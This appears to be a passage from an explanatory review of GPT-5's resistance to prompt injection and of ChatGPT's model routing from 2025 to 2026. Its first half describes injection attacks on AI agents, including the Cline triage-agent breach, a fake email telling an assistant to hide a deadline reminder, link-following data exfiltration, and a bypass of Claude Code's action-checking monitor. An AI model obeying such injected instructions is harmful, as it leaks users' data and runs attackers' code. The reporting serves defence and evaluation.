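When attackers had ten attempts, their success rate was only about six percentage points lower against GPT-5 than against o3, which is hard to call "a big improvement". With a single attempt, the rate roughly halved, so GPT-5 was a clearer advance against attackers who get one chance than against those who can keep trying. GPT-5 still had the best score of any model in the chart, though Willison noted that the chart left out Claude 4.

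### What happened after the warning

Willison's warning soon gained support. On 15 August, he wrote in *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) that the researcher Johann Rehberger was publishing one report a day on AI tools vulnerable to prompt injection. The reports already covered ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

A real breach had also occurred by March 2026. Cline's developers, who make an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could then use shared files to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Willison, the company didn't deal promptly with Khan's report of the flaw, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of Cline that installed another AI program on users' machines but did nothing worse.

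A second public contest tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers usually had to cause harm and also hide what they had done. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark a deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary.

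Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The Claude and GPT-5 models were among the most resistant, but the organisers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off, so its result can't be used to update the figure for gpt-5-thinking.

Attackers in the contest had some unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they also point out that even a low rate matters when an agent may process thousands of outside documents and messages a day.

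Contest scores also depend heavily on who is attacking, and the human contestants may have missed many attacks that would have worked. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by having it compete against other models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection succeeded, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. When OpenAI recreated the second contest's scenarios, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

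OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. The two smaller models failed against slightly fewer of the indirect attacks, 3.32% and 2.94%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further fall in attack success rates. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks from its newer contests and up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

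### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The same figure, 8.5%, was the worst result in the second contest and a very good one for Astra. In the contest it was a share of all attempts, including clumsy ones. For Astra it was the average chance of at least one success per scenario, using attacks that had already worked on some model. The main results measure different things:

| Test | Result | What the percentage measures |
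|---|---|---|
| ART benchmark | gpt-5-thinking: 56.8% | Behaviours triggered within 10 attempts, by direct or indirect attacks |
| Second contest | 13 models: 0.5% to 8.5% | All indirect attempts by human contestants |
| GPT-Red, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.05% | All attempts by an automated attacker |
| GPT-Red, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | All attempts by an automated attacker |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark | Sol: 27.0%; Astra: 8.5% | Chance of a success within 15 attempts, by indirect attacks |

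Testing models only with attacks that have already succeeded is enough to raise the measured success rate substantially. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of their contest's successful attacks on every model, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%.

The formula for repeated attempts doesn't make the two tests' results match either. Sol's 3.77% per attempt would give about 44% over 15 independent attempts, well above Gray Swan's estimate of 27.0%. Astra's 0.21% would give about 3%, well below Gray Swan's estimate of 8.5%. The two tests use different attacks, and OpenAI had trained both models to resist GPT-Red.

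Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In a test of injections delivered through search results and other tools, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a score of 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.910, where 1 is perfect. On an easier test using connectors, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models do too well on them. Its models have clearly become much harder to attack since late 2025, but none of these results reliably shows how many times harder they are to attack than GPT-5.

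### Willison's position in 2026

Willison has accepted much of this progress. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against following instructions in emails, and about 6,000 attempts failed. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) concluded that the companies' training did seem to make such attacks "much harder to pull off". He still advised against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

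Willison's preferred defence limits what a fooled model can do. He describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing one prevents the theft even if an injection succeeds. In June he praised ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode because it restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules instead of asking another AI model to spot attacks. He added that the need for such a mode implied that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

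Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic had limited the addresses that Claude's web tool could open, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already visited. The researcher Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links. A gap like this is at least easy to define and close, whereas training only makes a model less likely to obey future attacks.

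In August, Anthropic made a much bolder claim for an AI-based defence, the "auto mode" in its coding agent Claude Code, in which a separate model checks each action before it runs. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison replied that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how auto mode would stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine but bring in a program that steals data.

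The test is good evidence that the success rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4% could have produced the same result. If attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither calculation covers attacks unlike those in the test.

Within three weeks, Rehberger reported one such attack, a way to make Claude Code run harmful code in auto mode, which he said worked 80% of the time. Willison first presented it as a failure of Anthropic's protection against prompt injection, but then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never obeyed hidden instructions. It had unpacked a downloaded archive and run ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but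 it would harm a user just as much. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Willison agreed with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack should run only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts their access to files and the network.

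## What the public launch showed about model routing

Gray Swan ran its attacks on gpt-5-thinking directly, but ChatGPT users in August 2025 couldn't be sure that this model would answer them, because a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each message. The router broke on launch day, so some people got their first impression of GPT-5 from a faulty version.

### How the router worked

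OpenAI's system card describes the process, which begins before any model starts writing:

1. A message arrives in ChatGPT.
2. The router quickly weighs the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and any explicit request for more effort, such as "think hard about this".
3. The router sends the message to gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking, and that model writes the answer.
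4. Once the user has reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handles the remaining messages.

The router has to estimate how hard a question is before either model answers it. Length is not a reliable guide, because a short message may contain a difficult logic puzzle and a long one may only need a quick summary.

OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. When a user gets a poor answer from the fast model and switches to the reasoning model, OpenAI has evidence that the router chose badly. But only paying users could switch from a menu, and nobody switches because of an error they haven't noticed. Preferences can also mislead, as they did in April when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. Correctness is the most useful of the three signals, though the system card doesn't explain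 how OpenAI measured it.

Developers using the API don't go through the router, because they name the model in each request. The model called GPT-5 in the API is gpt-5-thinking.

Model routing predates GPT-5. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that combining several models this way went back to around 2018, and that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had also used a router.

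### What the preview testers saw

Willison called ChatGPT's version of GPT-5 a "weird hybrid", but he took his description of it from the system card and reported no test of the router. He wrote that he had "mainly explored full GPT-5" rather than the mini and nano versions. He also appears to have run his tests through the API, since he generated his pelican drawing at a specified reasoning level and printed a command that calls the API directly.

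His praise therefore probably applies mostly to gpt-5-thinking. He doesn't say whether his everyday use included ChatGPT, so he may have used the router there without mentioning it. Most questions from ChatGPT's users went to gpt-5-main, which had improved much less on OpenAI's main hallucination test.

The launch-day failure happened after the preview had ended, so none of the preview testers could have seen it. The router may also help explain Theo Browne's complaint that the released GPT-5 was not the model he had tested. If he had been using gpt-5-thinking and then got answers from gpt-5-main, he would have noticed a drop in quality even if OpenAI had changed neither model.

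### The first week

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 on 7 August and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. When they reopened old conversations, ChatGPT switched those with GPT-4o to GPT-5 and those with o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the removal "a big surprise" and noted that there was no notice period. Developers could still use the old models through the API.

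Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer reports that some people had lost a model they had built their work around, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper ones, while others missed GPT-4o's personality. One user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

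On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had not been working for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He said OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose between models. The failure may explain users' early complaints about GPT-5's intelligence, but not their complaints about losing GPT-4o, which a working router would not have brought back.

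Altman promised around noon California time that day to restore GPT-4o for subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. He later called the sudden removal a mistake. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users by 12 August. They could also turn on a setting that restored other models, including o3. GPT-5 now came with a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and Plus users could send GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages a week before a mini version took over.

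The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* described these options as a shift away from automatic routing. OpenAI had set out to simplify the menu but made it longer again within five days.

OpenAI also responded to the complaints about personality by making GPT-5 warmer on 15 August, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but Landymore later claimed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more sycophantic again.

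### Why experts disliked it

In his post of 8 August, Willison saw a good case for routing. Users previously had to choose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many never used the menu and stayed on GPT-4o, so they missed a year of progress. A router could give them a stronger model even if they didn't know it existed.

Willison thought the router made answers much less predictable for expert users, since the choice of model can greatly change the result. Someone who gets a bad answer wants to know whether to reword the question or try a stronger model. With a hidden router, they can't tell which model failed, and slightly rewording the question may send it to a different one. OpenAI partly addressed this when Altman promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

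Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, recommended selecting GPT-5 Thinking directly or adding a phrase such as "think harder" to the prompt. He also objected to the name "GPT-5", because users sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the weaker ones, even within one conversation.

OpenAI's own tests support Mollick. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered two and a half times as many questions correctly as gpt-5-thinking-mini. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of requests about non-violent crime, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Reviews of "GPT-5" that didn't say which model had answered therefore left out a major factor in the results.

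Willison was less sure how to judge the complaints about GPT-4o. One Reddit user relied on it for "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and Willison, who mostly used ChatGPT for research and code, wrote that he wouldn't know how to test that. This is a gap in his review, because readers couldn't have learned from it about the change that upset many users most. He also cited Casey Fiesler, a professor who comments on technology ethics. She argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that suddenly taking it away could hurt people who had come to depend on it.

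### What the usage figures show

Shortly after the launch, Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. These figures are the best evidence for routing. Plus users had been paying for access to models such as o3, yet on a typical day 93% of them didn't use one. The old menu wasn't getting reasoning models to people who might benefit from them.

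But the figures count people, and one routed message a day is enough to count someone. Suppose each free user sends five messages a day and the router independently sends a share p of messages to the reasoning model. The proportion of users who reach it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

This equals 7% when p is about 1.4%, or one message in seventy. Even after the increase, 93% of free users got no answer from a reasoning model on a given day. For them, the improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main mattered far more than gpt-5-thinking's capabilities.

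The figures also don't show whether the answers got better. The router may have sent easy questions to the reasoning model, making people wait for no benefit, and left hard ones with the fast model. To find out, OpenAI would need to give the same messages to both models and check how often the router had picked the one with the better answer. The system card scores the two models separately, so its results don't measure the router's choices. Some of the increase among Plus users may also have come from people choosing GPT-5 Thinking themselves, as Mollick advised.

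### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI soon also began using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where a user showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router began sending these to GPT-5 Instant instead on 3 October 2025. GPT-5 Instant could reply sooner, and OpenAI had trained it to handle such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

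This applied whenever someone had selected Auto or any model without reasoning, including GPT-4o. People who had regained access to GPT-4o could therefore still get answers from GPT-5 when they were most vulnerable. OpenAI had a good reason for this, because it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. But ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, so a user could miss the switch.

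### How routing ended for most users

GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, made model selection more complicated. GPT-5.1 Instant could reason briefly when a question seemed to need it, GPT-5.1 Thinking varied how long it reasoned, and GPT-5.1 Auto chose between the two. Willison had wondered whether the new features would replace the router. When he learned that they worked alongside it, he wrote that this felt "more confusing than the GPT-5 routing situation".

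A month later, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. News outlets credited the story to Wired, and OpenAI's release notes for 11 December confirm the change. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan kept the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people who lost it in the hundreds of millions, so "most users" is a fair description.

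OpenAI said it had made the change "to maximize choice". That explanation is weak, because OpenAI's note says free users could "still" choose Thinking, which implies they already could. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of Wired's report, says the router had reduced daily users because people preferred quick answers to better ones. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to the cost of reasoning models. Both explanations are plausible, and both would have given OpenAI a reason to make the change.

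The same preference for speed affected people who chose a reasoning model manually. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users liked faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which it restored on 4 February. Choosing a model made ChatGPT more predictable, but OpenAI could still change how long the model reasoned.

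OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, the models that had replaced it. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025, and Platformer had called for several months after the launch. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. Later in 2026, it gave o3 users 90 days.

### One model, with the user in control

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it planned to combine the fast model and the reasoning model into one "in the near future". For Plus and Pro users, this took almost exactly a year. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that the same model now gave both instant answers and more deeply reasoned ones. *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (Help Net Security, 2026) likewise reported that one model had replaced the separate ones. Users set the amount of reasoning with a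 slider. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button for harder questions.

The main changes since GPT-5's release are:

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Router chooses | Router chooses, or the user selects a model |
| December 2025 | Fast model unless the user selects Thinking | No change |
| March 2026 | No change | Automatic switching becomes a setting |
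| August 2026 | One model with a Think button | One model with a slider |
| September 2026 | No change | Automatic switching ends, except for safety |

After September, even the phrase Mollick had recommended stopped working on Plus and Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said in October that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the reasoning level. The Business plan kept an optional setting for automatic reasoning.

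By November 2026, GPT-6 Sol handled every level from Instant to Extra High for paying users, although the Plus plan stopped at High. The Pro level used GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT could still switch models when someone reached a usage limit. Free users had a version of Luna, which OpenAI's help page called GPT-5.6 Luna and its release notes called GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI merged its fast and reasoning models but still runs several models in ChatGPT. It also largely stopped using software to decide how much reasoning a question needs. Free users are therefore in much the same position as before GPT-5, when fewer than 1% of them used a reasoning model on a given day.

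Users probably lose less by not using the Think button than they did before, because the default model is much better. On OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default.
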